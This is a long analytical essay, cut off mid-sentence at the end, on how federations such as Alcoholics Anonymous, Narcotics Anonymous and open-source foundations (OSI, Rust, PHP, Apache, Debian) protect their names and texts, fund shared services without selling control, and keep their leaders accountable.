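A committee of delegates to the 1993 Conference of Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) came to doubt that AA should sue over the use of its symbol. It relied on Bill W.'s commentary on the Conference's charter, where he called a public lawsuit a public controversy, which AA's Tradition forbids. The committee suspected that suing would do more harm inside AA than outsiders could do to the symbol. It also argued that members could preserve the symbol's meaning even if outsiders printed it. The Conference let local groups decide whether to use medallions, and decided that AA should neither produce nor license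 them. Soon afterwards, the trustees stopped protecting the symbol, and AA began removing it from its own literature.

AA's General Service Office later gave a more practical reason. Its *Use of the Circle / Triangle Symbol* (2021) describes increasingly costly efforts to defend the symbol, which took resources away from AA's main purpose. *Circle & Triangle*, a page from an unofficial publisher of AA texts, argues that AA never had a sound claim to the symbol because temperance societies had used it long before AA existed. Both accounts could be true, since a weak claim would also have been expensive to defend, but an unofficial publisher has an interest in making AA's property claims look weak.

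AA gave up some trademarks but kept others, and it still opposes unauthorised use of "A.A.", "Alcoholics Anonymous" and "The Big Book", the nickname of its main text. Al-Anon, a related fellowship for the relatives and friends of alcoholics, did not follow AA's example. It registered its names and logos on the advice of the manager of AA's own office, and it still holds three registered symbols.

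### Suing members over the text

Copyright controls the copying of a text, whatever title the copy carries. AA failed to renew its American copyright on the first two editions of the Big Book, so anyone in the United States may print them. In other countries AA could still go to court over copying, and it ended up in litigation with its own members.

In 1986 eight AA areas in Mexico broke away from the national organisation and formed their own, Sección México. The same year A.A. World Services chose a single reviewed Spanish translation to publish, according to *A Brief History of the AA Big Book*. In 1987 the US and Canadian Conference changed its charter to give the established service organisation in each country the exclusive licence to publish AA's literature. Sección México asked for a licence several times without success.

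Sección México, the breakaway side, gives its account of what happened next in its *Reporte de la Primera Reunión Internacional de Servicios Mundiales de Alcohólicos Anónimos* (1997). It says that in 1994 police seized all of its literature and a judge sentenced one of its members to a year in prison. It accuses A.A. World Services of orchestrating the criminal complaint through the rival Mexican organisation. The report also includes a German member's account of his own case. He says that his group printed Big Books and gave thousands away, and that a German court ruled against him in February 1997. At a hearing that April, a lawyer offered to represent him without charge, and the two sides settled.

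The quarrel was partly about price. An American speaker at the Mexican meeting said his group bought pocket Big Books for $1.25 from an unofficial publisher, compared with $4 from A.A. World Services. Supporters of the lawsuits said they were protecting the message from distortion. Distortion is a reasonable worry with a translation, but Sección México insisted that it printed the original text and had its members check it.

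The dispute was also about who counted as AA. Individuals can join simply by saying they are members, but national organisations cannot. The Sección México report says that AA's World Service Meeting, a gathering of delegates from many countries, shut Sección México out in 1988, and that its rival used the court cases to present itself as the only real AA in Mexico. The exclusive licence gave AA a way to recognise one organisation and withhold books from another, even though its Traditions provide no procedure for expelling either.

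Narcotics Anonymous (NA), a separate fellowship modelled on AA, had a similar fight in the United States. In 1990 some members printed a cheap version of its main book, the Basic Text. This version, which became known as the "Baby Blue", combined nine chapters from one old edition with a chapter from an even older one. The members objected to the official book's price, to changes in later editions and to how NA's conference made decisions. NA's leaders set out their response in a memo, *Summary and update on illegal Basic Text publication* (Duquette, Bernstein and Tooredman, 1990).

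Before going to court, the trustees sent an open letter in June asking members to refuse the book, and the office published a fourteen-page defence of its rights in September. Talks with one of the main people behind the printing failed in October. The three bodies that oversee NA's worldwide services then voted 4–0, 10–0 and 12–0 to sue, and filed the case in Pennsylvania on 30 November.

The memo exaggerated when it warned that NA might lose its rights to the text forever if it didn't sue at once. Under American law, a copyright owner doesn't lose the copyright by tolerating some copying, although a long delay can weaken a particular claim. The warning would have been more accurate for a trademark, which an owner can lose by letting others use it without control.

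Duquette and colleagues were more realistic about what a court could achieve. While NA took printers to trial one by one, they wrote, others were starting up, and "only N.A. unity can preserve our common welfare". In January 1991 the two sides reached an agreement before the judge under which the defendant would stop printing. In 1993 NA adopted a formal trust that sets out who controls its literature. NA later let groups reprint texts for their own use in limited circumstances, which conceded part of what the dissidents wanted.

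### A term nobody owns

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) polices the use of the term "open source" without owning a trademark on it. Bruce Perens and another programmer, Eric Raymond, founded this American non-profit in 1998. Its Open Source Definition is Debian's ten guidelines with the references to Debian removed. The founders hoped to make "open source" a trademark but gave up in 1999 because the phrase was too descriptive to register. OSI therefore cannot sue for trademark infringement, whoever calls a program open source.

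The Open Source Initiative (OSI) reviews licences and publishes a list of those that meet its definition of open source. Companies, governments and software projects use the list to decide what to accept, so software under an unlisted licence attracts fewer users. In 2018 the database company MongoDB wrote a licence requiring anyone who sold its program as an online service to publish the code for the whole service. MongoDB asked OSI to approve the licence but withdrew the request in 2019 after heavy criticism. When another company, Elastic, adopted the same licence in 2021, OSI's board said publicly that it was not open source. Elastic added an approved licence in 2024 and announced that its search software was open source again.

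Elastic also had commercial reasons to return, but it evidently thought the label was worth having. OSI's authority depends on other people continuing to use its list, and OSI would have little recourse if large buyers accepted a looser meaning of "open source". It has since tried to extend that authority to AI with a separate definition.

The law can still help a little, even without a trademark on "open source". In 2022 an American appeals court upheld an order against a company that had advertised a version of the Neo4j database as "free and open source". Neo4j's owner had sued, and it won this part of the case because the advertising was false. The company had removed a restriction from the licence without the right to do so.

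### When enforcement costs trust

The owner of a name can lose goodwill by proposing strict rules for its use, even before it sues anyone. In April 2023 the Rust Foundation, a non-profit that owns the name and logo of the Rust programming language, published a draft trademark policy for comment. The draft discouraged programmers from putting "Rust" in the names of their own software packages, which many had done for years. It also set conditions for events that used the name, including a ban on carrying firearms. Programmers protested loudly, and some started a fork called Crab. The foundation apologised for how it had handled the process and published a heavily revised draft in November 2024.

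The foundation had a legitimate reason to act, since a trademark soon stops offering protection if it can be applied to anything. But the draft treated the people who had made the name valuable as possible infringers. A rule against selling a doctored Rust compiler as the official one would probably have caused little trouble.

Adult Children of Alcoholics (ACA), another twelve-step fellowship, chose an easier target in 2024 when it sued sellers of counterfeit copies of its main book on Amazon and other sites. Bill D. (2024), in *Update on Counterfeit BRB lawsuit*, reports that the suit helped ACA intervene before the counterfeiters received any proceeds. The buyers thought they were getting the fellowship's own edition, so the suit protected members instead of punishing them. Bill D. was ACA's general manager and would naturally present the suit as a success.

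ACA argues more strongly against members who share free digital copies of its book. According to ACA WSO's *Copyright infringement ultimately hurts more than it helps*, the fellowship had closed its office and nearly voted to disband before the book appeared in 2006. Book sales now pay for much of its work. This is a fair argument for charging, but relying on sales also gives the office a financial reason to see a free copy as a threat, even when the copy is accurate and reaches someone who couldn't afford the book.

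Members may object to a lawsuit even when the defendant is an outsider. In 2017 A.A. World Services sued to stop the auction of the Big Book's original typescript, which sellers expected to fetch $2 million to $3 million. Fox News reported that AA said a previous owner had left it the manuscript. The Fox News opinion column *Alcoholics Anonymous goes to court and its members are livid* described outrage among members and quoted the Big Book's line about having "ceased fighting anything or anyone".

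It is hard to tell how much lasting damage such anger does, partly because most of the evidence for harm comes from people who were already angry. Figures collected by Arthur S. put AA's estimated membership at about 1.99 million in 1998, soon after the Mexican and German cases, and 2.2 million in 2001. Those totals show no exodus, but they are crude, and Sección México's groups were already missing from AA's lists.

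Lawsuits are probably easiest to justify when they stop someone from deceiving the public about who made a thing. The Amazon counterfeits were deceptive in this way. The Baby Blue is a closer call, because it presented an unapproved text as NA's own. The case against Sección México looks weakest, if its books really contained the original text, since readers got the same message at a lower price.

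A federation can also help readers identify the official version without banning the others. When AA dropped the circle and triangle, it began printing this sentence in its books instead: "This is AA General Service Conference-approved literature."

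## Paying for shared services without selling control

Somebody has to pay for the office that prints a federation's books, defends its name or runs its servers. Members seldom give enough, and a company or a rich admirer often offers to cover the rest. Even a sincere offer may give the donor influence that members never agreed to.

Donors gain control most plainly when they buy a reserved seat on the board, because the seat comes with a vote. A large donor may not need a seat to influence decisions. Suppose a foundation spends $1 million a year and one company gives $400,000 of it. The directors know what they would have to cut if the company left, so they will probably ask its opinion before deciding anything it cares about, even if it never threatens to leave and doesn't know they are worried. Sponsors do sometimes leave. Ruby Central, which runs the RubyGems package service, lost one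 worth $250,000 a year before the 2025 fight over control of that service. Gifts can also carry conditions, which is why the Python Software Foundation turned down a $1.5 million American government grant in 2025.

A company can also gain power over a movement without giving it money, by employing the people who do its work. Their manager sets their priorities and can move them to other work.

### Alcoholics Anonymous and outside money

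AA's founders originally wanted a large gift. In December 1937 Bill W. and some friends met associates of John D. Rockefeller Jr. in New York, hoping for money to pay for hospitals, full-time workers and a book. One of the associates visited the Akron group and recommended a gift of $50,000. Rockefeller gave $5,000, mostly for the two founders' living costs. He said he was afraid that money would spoil the movement, and he thought it should soon support itself. In February 1940 he arranged a dinner for wealthy acquaintances, where his son Nelson told them that AA needed their goodwill more than their money. Rockefeller and his guests then gave a total of about $3,000 a year until 1945, when AA told them it no longer needed help.

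Bill W.'s essay on the seventh Tradition describes how, in 1948, the trustees of the foundation that ran AA's office refused a $10,000 bequest and resolved to refuse any similar gift. They did so even though the office was short of money because the groups were not sending enough, and even though they had heard that other people had set aside about half a million dollars for AA in their wills. They feared that trustees with outside money could run things without listening to the members, and that members would stop contributing to a rich office. Outside money can therefore weaken a federation even if the donor asks for nothing, because it makes the centre less dependent on its own groups.

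Besides refusing outside contributions, the long form of the seventh Tradition calls large gifts from any source unwise, including those from members, and warns against saving more than a prudent reserve. Gorfinkel, in *Alcoholics Anonymous vs. Best Practices*, an article for people who run American non-profits, points out how unusual this is. AA takes no government contracts or corporate sponsorship, and it doesn't raise funds from the public.

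Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) lets a member give its New York office up to $7,500 a year and leave it up to $12,500 in a will, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About A.A. Contributions*. AA's *Quarterly Report First Quarter 2025* (2025) shows a budget of $11 million in contributions for 2025. A member who gave the yearly maximum would supply less than 0.07% of that, so the office can ignore any one donor who threatens to stop giving.

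AA has raised these limits substantially. SENY's *2023 Conference Committee on Finance* (2023), a presentation from AA's southeastern New York area, shows the limit on bequests rising from $100 to $200 in 1967 and reaching $10,000 in 2019. In 2025 the Conference raised it to the present $12,500, more than sixty times the 1967 limit. American consumer prices rose roughly tenfold over the same period. The yearly limit for a living member was still $5,000 in 2023.

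Groups may give as much as they like, so a rich member could avoid the limits by putting $50,000 in his own group's basket for the group to pass on. According to Alcoholics Anonymous' *Contributions and Self-Support*, the online payment system doesn't enforce the yearly limit, so finance staff check contributions by hand. They would presumably notice $50,000 from one group, but the rule depends mostly on members not wanting to get round it.

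### Where self-support falls short

Members' contributions to AA's office reached a record in 2024 but covered only 60% of its operating expenses, according to Alcoholics Anonymous' *Quarterly Financial Report* (2025). Most of the rest came from selling books. A $12 hardback of the Big Book costs $6.12 to print and mail, which leaves the office $5.88.

| AA's New York office, January to June | 2024 | 2025 |
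|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $5.57 million | $4.64 million |
| Literature income after printing and mailing | $3.67 million | $4.35 million |
| Operating expenses before depreciation | $9.18 million | $9.34 million |
| Surplus, including other income | $530,000 | $56,000 |

In the first half of 2025, contributions paid for about half of the office's expenses. By the end of September they were about $1,018,000 behind the previous year, according to an appeal to members from Alcoholics Anonymous (2025). Part of the fall was a return to normal after an appeal in late 2023 brought in unusually large sums. Literature income has also declined over a longer period. It averaged a little over $9 million a year from 2015 to 2019, dropped to $6.7 million in 2023, and was projected to recover only to $8.3 million in 2025.

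AA aims to keep a reserve that covers nine to twelve months of expenses, but as of September 2025 it covered only 6.2 months. A year earlier it covered 6.41 months, and Alcoholics Anonymous (2024) estimated that reaching nine would take another $4.8 million.

Many groups send the office nothing. Alcoholics Anonymous' *Conference Advisory Actions of the 76th General Service Conference* (2026) includes draft pamphlet wording that delegates sent back to committee. According to the draft, running the office in 2025 cost $356.37 per group, and the average gift among groups that gave was $344.25. Those groups would have had to give $1,045.11 each to cover the whole cost. Dividing $356.37 by $1,045.11 gives 0.34, so only about a third of groups contributed. This is Olson's problem again, since a group that sends no money can still use the directory and the office's services.

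AA's magazine is in a worse position. The *Grapevine* lost $851,732 in 2024 and has relied on transfers from the reserve. It doesn't accept contributions, even from members, so its income has to come from subscriptions and books. In Great Britain, AA's national board spent about £102,000 more than it received in the year to September 2023 and £233,000 more the next year, then had a small surplus in 2025, according to OpenCharities' *The General Service Board Of Alcoholics Anonymous (Great Britain) Ltd*.

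Selling books is much safer than taking sponsorship, because buyers get no say in the fellowship. But it isn't quite self-support, since some of the income comes from outside buyers of the Big Book, such as treatment centres and prisons. The office also gains financially from having something new to sell. AA released a *Plain Language Big Book* in November 2024, and it was the main reason that literature income rose the following year. Alcoholics Anonymous' *2025 Q3 GSB Board Committee Meeting Reports* (2025) mentions letters of concern about the new book, and others about withholding contributions because of a lack of transparency over changes to literature.

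Bill W. wanted members to be able to threaten to withhold their money. He explained in the Twelve Concepts that the Conference's charter is not a legal document and that the Conference relies on tradition and the groups' control of funding to make the trustees listen. The trustees approve the budget, but the groups can decline to pay for it. This power works rather like a vote when thousands of small donors share it, but a single large donor who held it could steer the movement alone.

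AA can survive with an underfunded office because its groups pay their own rent and run their own meetings. If the office cut its staff by a third, new groups might wait longer for a reply, but few meetings would close. A software foundation has less room to cut spending if it pays the people who fix security flaws, since everyone who runs the software depends on their work.

### What sponsors get from software foundations

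Software projects also lack a weekly meeting like AA's, where members can pass a basket for donations. Many people who use a programming language have never heard of the foundation that looks after it, while the companies that depend on the language know what they would lose without it. Foundations therefore ask companies for money, and they offer very different things in return.

In *How many open source board seats can sponsorship buy?*, Robertson (2026) compared the rules and boards of nine organisations as they stood on 15 November 2026.

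| Organisation | What it looks after | What payment buys | Board seats tied to payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP Foundation | A programming language | Seats, by written rule | 6 of 10; the rules allow 7 |
| OpenJS Foundation | JavaScript projects such as Node.js | Seats, by written rule | 4 of 8; no upper limit |
| MariaDB Foundation | A database | An entry in a board pool | Unknown; 5 of 9 directors represent companies |
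| W3C | Web standards | One vote per member | None by price; members elect 7 of 11 |
| TYPO3 Association | Website software | One vote per member | 0 of 6 |
| Drupal Association | Website software | A logo | 0 of 11 |
| Joomla | Website software | A logo | 0 of 7 |
| WordPress Foundation | Website software | No seat | 0 of 3 |
| MySQL | A database | Nothing; Oracle owns it | 0 of 7 |

At W3C and TYPO3, members have equal votes regardless of how much they pay. This stops the richest company from outvoting the others, although people who don't pay still have no vote. MariaDB is hard to classify because its bylaws don't mention the pool, and Robertson could not establish how a company gets from the pool to the board.

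The PHP Foundation has the most detailed rules. It reserves up to three board seats for Platinum sponsors, who each pay $100,000 a year. Other sponsors can fill up to four seats, and community representatives get at least three. A company can keep its seat when its representative leaves. In September 2026, Brent Roose replaced Roman Pronskiy in the Platinum seat held by their employer, JetBrains, which sells programming tools (Barron, 2026, *Roman Pronskiy Leaves The PHP Foundation Board and Brent Roose Joins*). The rest of the board approved Roose unanimously. Pronskiy had also been the foundation's first executive director, so for a time one sponsor's representative ran its daily business as well.

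Strategic decisions, such as approving the budget or amending the foundation's rules, require two-thirds of the whole board. For ten directors:

- 2/3 × 10 ≈ 6.67, so a proposal needs 7 votes.
- If sponsors hold six seats, they are one vote short, and the other four directors can block them.
- If sponsors hold seven seats, they have enough votes on their own, and the other three directors cannot block them.

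Sponsors now hold six of the ten board seats. The four community directors can still block a strategic decision if they all vote together, but any four sponsor directors can block the community's strategic proposals too. Ordinary decisions need only a simple majority of the votes cast, so the six sponsor directors can pass them without community support if they vote together.

The rules also give sponsors a way to reach two-thirds without a seventh seat. The board sets its own size each year. A change of size normally needs a two-thirds vote, but if it fails in at least four votes, each at least four weeks apart, a simple majority can decide it. Six sponsor directors could use this rule to reduce the board to nine seats when a community director's term ended, leaving three community directors, the minimum, and giving sponsors exactly two-thirds. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the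 foundation could prevent it by requiring two-thirds for every change of size.

This arithmetic assumes that the sponsors vote as a bloc, which they may rarely do. JetBrains and Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, are both Platinum sponsors but are in different businesses. The board also looks for consensus before it votes. PHP's contributors, not the foundation, decide what goes into the language, in a separate vote. The board controls the money, and therefore which developers the foundation employs and what they work on.

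OpenJS has no equivalent of PHP's ceiling. Each Platinum member appoints a director, while Gold and Silver members elect theirs, according to OpenJS Foundation's *2024 OpenJS Board of Directors* (2024). The community gets two seats. If four more companies joined at the Platinum level and nothing else changed, the seats tied to payment would rise from half the board (4 of 8) to two-thirds (8 of 12).

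### Apache's rule and the programmers' wages

Apache's sponsors get public thanks and a logo on a web page, but they can't buy a board seat or a say in any project. Individuals hold every position, and a committer who changes jobs keeps commit rights. The foundation's members, who are also individuals, elect its nine directors. Apache generally doesn't pay people to write its projects' code, so a sponsor can't use a donation to order a new feature.

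Many of those programmers are still paid for their work, usually by their employers. An Apache project can publish a release once three members of its committee approve and approvals outnumber objections. A company that employs three committee members can therefore supply all the approvals it needs, unless too many others object. Apache expects committee members to act as individuals, but a programmer whose manager wants a feature by March will know which vote the manager prefers without being told.

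Apache's board can step in when one company dominates a project, but the project may suffer because the board can't easily replace the company's programmers. In 2016 the board objected to the influence of DataStax, which employed many of the leading developers of the database Apache Cassandra. DataStax's co-founder gave up the chair of the project's committee, and the company said it would contribute less. Programmers at other companies that used Cassandra kept it going, but version 4.0 didn't appear until 2021, almost six years after version 3.0, though other things probably contributed to the delay.

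In *Who holds open source leadership when companies pay for the code?*, Robertson (2026) counted the representatives of WordPress's volunteer teams by employer from 2018 to 2026. The representatives run their teams' meetings and raise problems with the rest of the project. Automattic's employees held between 13% and 26% of the positions each year, and no other company had more than three positions in any year. Automattic's share peaked in 2023, when its employees held 10 of 38 positions, across 8 of the 14 teams.

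A quarter of the positions is well short of control, but the count probably understates Automattic's influence, because team representatives have little formal power and Automattic's chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, also leads the WordPress project. The company currently pledges 93 people and 2,134 hours a week to WordPress, or about 53 full-time workers. In January 2025, during a legal dispute with the hosting company WP Engine, it cut its paid work on the project from several thousand hours a week to about 45, which put at least as much pressure on the project as a sponsor with a reserved seat could have. It reversed the cut a few months later.

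Some projects limit how many leadership positions one employer's staff may hold. Robertson found such limits at Node.js, OpenJS and W3C, but not at WordPress, PHP or Drupal. Node.js lets no employer have more than a quarter of the voting members of its technical steering committee. If a member changes jobs and puts an employer over the limit, someone has to leave the committee. The rule keeps one company from outvoting everyone else, but a company can still employ most of the people who write the code. A stricter rule would drive away contributors the project needs.

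### The case for sponsor seats

Without steady sponsors, PHP depended on one or two employers to pay its developers. Around 2017 or 2018, only two people were paid to work on the language, Pronskiy told Open Source Pledge, a campaign that asks companies to pay for the software they use. In November 2021 Nikita Popov, one of PHP's most active developers, was about to leave JetBrains, which had paid him to work on it. Companies that relied on PHP set up the PHP Foundation that month to end this dependence.

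One Platinum sponsorship brings in as much money as 290 average contributing AA groups. A company may also pay more readily if it can watch how the foundation spends the money. But selling seats doesn't guarantee a foundation much money. In Igalia's *Magic Piles of Money*, Robin Bender Ginn, who runs OpenJS, described its staff as herself, two half-time people, and some employees it shares with others.

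Reserved seats also make influence easier to see. Anyone can look up who sits on PHP's board and which company each sponsor director represents, and the foundation publishes its income and spending. To measure Automattic's influence on WordPress, Robertson had to go through nine years of team records and work out who employed whom. If PHP abolished its sponsor seats, JetBrains could still pay programmers to work on the language, but its influence would be harder for outsiders to measure.

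But people who can see a problem can't always stop it. In *Does publishing open source finances give members a say?*, Robertson (2026) looked at eight organisations that publish at least some of their finances, including PHP and OpenJS. None lets people outside the board vote on the annual budget. TYPO3 members can choose some of the projects that get money, but only 112 of the 1,134 members took part in its 2026 assembly.

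A foundation could keep much of the benefit with fewer sponsor seats. On a ten-seat board, three sponsor directors could speak, vote and see the accounts, but they couldn't pass or block a strategic decision without votes from other directors. Some companies might refuse to pay $100,000 a year for so little power, although Drupal and Joomla have sponsors who get only their logo displayed.

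## Choosing decision-makers and keeping them answerable

Members can lose control of a federation's board even if no sponsor has a seat on it. The people who do the federation's daily work gain knowledge, contacts and a reputation that other members lack, and after a few years they may be very hard to replace.

### Michels's iron law and Freeman's hidden leaders

The sociologist Robert Michels gave the classic account of this problem in *Political Parties* (1911). He looked mainly at the German Social Democrats, a mass party that he had once belonged to and that campaigned for democracy. He found a small group of officials running it, and reasoned that if this could happen there, it could happen anywhere. He called the tendency the iron law of oligarchy, an oligarchy being a small group whose power the rest cannot easily take away. His argument goes roughly like this:

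1. Thousands of members can't meet to settle every question, so they hand the daily work to a few people.
2. The work takes skill. Somebody has to negotiate, keep accounts and edit the party newspaper, and members come to depend on the people who can.
3. These officials learn things that other members don't know. They also control the newspaper, the money and the agenda.
4. Most members are too busy or too grateful to oppose them, and a challenger has no record in office to point to.
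5. The officials come to rely on their posts for income and standing, so they start to put the organisation's survival, and their own place in it, ahead of its purpose.

At the end of this process, members can still vote, but they have little chance of voting officials out. To do so, they would need an experienced rival candidate and a way to reach other members that the officials don't control.

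The political scientist Jo Freeman argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, which began as a talk in 1970, that a movement can't avoid the problem by having no leaders. She was active in the American women's liberation movement, where many groups rejected officers and formal rules on principle. In her experience, a few friends still led these groups, talking between meetings and listening mainly to one another. They were unelected, so members couldn't vote them out, and newcomers couldn't learn rules that nobody admitted existed. Freeman wanted groups to assign jobs openly, make people report back, share information widely, and rotate jobs slowly enough for people to learn them.

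She also thought unstructured groups were bad at getting things done. Robertson (2026) recalls a small example in *How do open source projects make decisions*. In 2015 she joined a WordPress working group that met weekly to improve the software for new users. Its volunteers wrote recommendations, but the person who led the meetings left to test a new release. Robertson has found no record that the recommendations reached anyone who could act on them.

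Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tested Michels's law in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), using the editing records of 683 wikis hosted by the company Wikia. A wiki is a website that its readers can edit, and each has administrators who can block users and delete pages. As a wiki grew, it became less likely to appoint new administrators. Existing administrators did more of the editing on pages about running the wiki, and they undid more edits by experienced contributors.

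Records from hundreds of communities are much better evidence than the history of one party. But administrators may also have more disputes to settle as a wiki grows, and they may be right to undo a well-meant edit. Shaw and Hill measured the problem but did not compare remedies.

### Alcoholics Anonymous: short terms and a hat

In the United States and Canada, Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) connects its groups to its central board through a chain of elections:

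- Each group may elect a general service representative.
- The representatives of nearby groups form a district and elect a district committee member.
- The representatives and committee members of a larger area meet in an assembly and elect a delegate. There are 93 areas, so each delegate speaks for several hundred groups.
- The delegates attend the yearly General Service Conference, where they hold more than two-thirds of the votes. The trustees, some other directors and some office staff hold the rest.
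- Twenty-one trustees, seven of whom are not alcoholics, oversee the office between Conferences. The board formally elects new trustees, but the Conference can reject them.

Jobs rotate at every level. A delegate normally serves one two-year term and then steps down for good, and even the office staff swap assignments every couple of years. Bill W. described how people react to rotation in his essay on the second Tradition. The founder of a local group runs everything until the members vote in a committee. Some founders accept this and become "elder statesmen" whose advice people seek. Others, the "bleeding deacons", keep campaigning to get their position back.

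Rotation works directly against Michels's fourth step, since an incumbent who can't stand again has no advantage. It does less about the third step, because a delegate attends only two Conferences, each about a week long, while an office manager may have been reading the files for twenty years.

AA chooses its delegates, and many of its trustees, by what it calls the Third Legacy procedure. (The three legacies are recovery, unity and service.) The rules in AA's service manual are as follows:

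1. Everyone votes for one candidate on a written ballot. A candidate with two-thirds of the votes wins at once.
2. After the second ballot, candidates with less than a fifth of the votes drop out, although the top two always stay in.
3. After the third ballot, candidates with less than a third drop out, with the same exception.
4. After the fourth, the weakest candidate drops out if more than two remain. The meeting then decides by simple majority whether to hold a fifth and last ballot.
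5. If there is still no winner, somebody puts the names of the leading candidates in a hat and draws one.

Suppose two candidates remain, and one faction has 60% of the votes while the other has 40%. If nobody switches, the winner is drawn from the hat, and each candidate has an even chance. The larger faction then has a 1 in 16 chance of winning four such elections in a row, whereas under majority rule it would win all four. The larger faction can avoid the draw only by nominating someone whom part of the other side will accept, so the procedure rewards compromise. However, it also gives a candidate whom 60% of the voters opposed an even chance of taking office, and it doesn't help a minority smaller than a third, which can't force a draw.

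Alcoholics Anonymous' *The Twelve Concepts* describes three rights that govern relations between the people who hold these posts. The "Right of Decision" lets boards, committees and staff use their own judgement within their duties. The "Right of Participation" gives people a vote in reasonable proportion to their responsibility, which is why some paid staff vote at the Conference. Under the "Right of Appeal", a minority can expect a hearing and a member with a personal grievance can expect careful attention. In practice, the chair of an AA meeting often invites the losing side to speak after a vote, and someone who voted with the majority may then ask for a second vote.

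The first of these rights protects leaders from members more than it protects members from leaders. Bill W. didn't want delegates to arrive with fixed instructions from home, because then they couldn't respond to what they heard. The Concepts also give the trustees the lead on policy and finance, and let them elect every director of AA's publishing companies. Members can restrain the trustees mainly through the Conference's votes and by withholding their groups' contributions.

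In his dissertation, *Becoming Bureaucratic*, Awbrey (2008) concludes that internal disputes, and pressure to resemble other organisations in the field of recovery, had made AA a bureaucracy. He disagrees with several scholars he cites who thought that AA had broken Michels's law, a view some of AA's admirers share. He divides AA's history into stages using the sociologist Max Weber's three types of authority. Until 1949 AA depended on Bill W.'s charisma. From 1950 until his death in 1971, Bill W. was more of a father figure, and the Traditions carried the authority of custom. From 1972 authority rested increasingly on written rules and a professional office.

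Awbrey compared AA with Narcotics Anonymous (NA), which borrowed AA's Steps and Traditions but had a much more troubled history. He counts five stages in NA's history, including a second charismatic leader in the late 1970s and a period of "office bureaucrats" in the 1980s. He treats the two fellowships' principles as the same, so he attributes any difference between them to another cause. The principles were only partly the same, because NA didn't adopt its own Twelve Concepts until 1992. Still, the comparison suggests that good written principles don't determine who ends up in charge.

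Bureaucracy is also different from oligarchy. An office can have career staff, job descriptions and files and still answer to delegates who can refuse its plans. Awbrey gives good reason to doubt the claim that AA has no real organisation, but members could still control that organisation.

### Apache's lazy consensus and vetoes

Apache relies much less on elections. For everyday decisions its projects use "lazy consensus", in which a developer announces a plan on the mailing list, typically waits 72 hours and goes ahead if nobody objects. Robertson quotes Apache's summary of the rule, "silence gives assent". This spares volunteers from voting on everything, but it favours people who read the list every day, and silence may only mean that nobody noticed the plan.

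A committer can also veto a code change by voting −1, but the veto counts only if the objector gives a technical reason. Nobody can override a valid veto, so supporters have to revise the change or persuade the objector to withdraw the veto. Committers can't veto a release, which needs only the majority described earlier. A stubborn developer can use the veto to hold up a change but not to push one through, which makes it a poor tool for taking over a project.

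Each project's management committee reports to Apache's board, monthly for its first three months and then quarterly. The reports cover releases, new members and any trouble. The board can ask questions, replace the chair or close the project.

At Apache, the people in charge mostly choose their own colleagues. A project's committee picks its new members, who serve without a fixed term. Apache's members elect the board every year, but they also decide who becomes a member. This resembles the self-perpetuating leadership that Michels described. The main check on it is that most mailing lists are public, so a newcomer can read nearly everything the chair can, and leaders have less private knowledge to rely on.

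The Incubator studies offer at most slight support for these procedures, and they didn't test whether vetoes or quarterly reports kept anyone in check.

### Debian's elected leader

Debian's developers elect a project leader every year. The leader represents Debian, approves spending and appoints delegates to particular jobs, but can't order a developer to do anything. Developers can overrule or recall the leader by a simple majority in a general vote. In 2006 they held a recall vote on the leader, Anthony Towns, who had backed an outside scheme to pay Debian's release managers, and kept him.

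Voters rank the candidates, as they do the options in Debian's other votes. A made-up election with 100 voters shows why this matters:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Ana | Ben | Cara |
| 35 | Cara | Ben | Ana |
| 25 | Ben | Cara | Ana |

If only first choices counted, Ana would win, although 60 voters like her least. Debian instead compares the candidates in pairs. Ben beats Ana by 60 to 40 and Cara by 65 to 35, so he wins. Like AA's draw from a hat, this method weakens a large faction that the other voters dislike, but it doesn't rely on chance.

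The method only helps if people want the job. In 2019 nobody had volunteered to lead Debian by the deadline, so the project had to extend it by a week. Debian has no term limit, and in 2023 Jonathan Carter stood unopposed for his fourth term, though voters could still have chosen "None of the above".

Siobhán O'Mahony and Fabrizio Ferraro followed Debian from 1993 to 2006 in *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (2007). Debian's first leaders ran the project largely as they saw fit. After one of these leaders, Bruce Perens, had caused a good deal of friction, developers wrote a constitution that gave the leader formal authority but limited it with votes. The yearly election campaigns then let developers try out different ideas of the leader's role. O'Mahony and Ferraro compared developers' contributions with the posts they held and found that organisation-building work,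 such as coordinating people, came to count for more relative to technical work.

Debian's leaders therefore changed as its members' wishes changed. But Debian is a single project, and its developers already intended to limit their leaders when they wrote the rules.

Formal limits may also matter less than a leader's habits. For years, the founder of the programming language Python had the final say on every proposal. According to Robertson, the founder or his delegate agreed with the community in 99% of the cases where the community had a view. He may have followed the community, or people may have argued for what they expected him to accept.

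### The Open Source Initiative's advisory elections

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which keeps the list of approved open-source licences, began holding public votes for some of its board seats more than a decade ago. Its old web page *OSI Board of Directors* called the board "member-elected". Individual members voted for four of the ten directors, and affiliates, which are organisations that support OSI, voted for another four. But the results were advisory, and the board made the appointments.

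OSI generally followed the votes in its advisory elections, so their advisory status attracted little attention until 2025. That year Bradley Kuhn and Richard Fontana, a former director, ran together as reformers. Their most important proposal, according to a petition quoted by FOSS Force (2025), was to repeal OSI's new definition of open-source AI. They also wanted to revise the agreement that directors sign. In *We all know OSI elections are advisory-only*, posted on a Linux news site, Fontana (rfontana, 2025) criticised a clause that expects directors to "support publicly all Board decisions".

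Voting closed on 17 March. Kuhn's *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* (2025) says that an hour later OSI told the candidates to sign the agreement before it released the results, and gave them 47 hours to do so. He says they had learned at orientation that nobody needed to sign before the board appointed them. Kuhn and Fontana returned a signed agreement, but OSI's executive director replied that it wasn't the one the board had sent, according to Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election* (2025).

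OSI left Kuhn, Fontana and a third candidate, Bentley Hensel, out of the final count. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025), two of the three had not signed the current agreement and one had returned it late. OSI had a legitimate interest in directors who accept its rules, and it said it would ask future candidates to sign an agreement when they were nominated. But by enforcing the condition after people had voted, the board removed two of its leading critics from the count. Without a full count, nobody outside OSI can tell whether they would have won.

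The number of voters was small. OSI counted 47 valid ballots from affiliates for two seats and 148 from individuals for one. It used a ranked system in which a candidate needs a quota of votes to be sure of a seat. For v valid ballots and s seats, the quota is v / (s + 1), rounded down, plus one:

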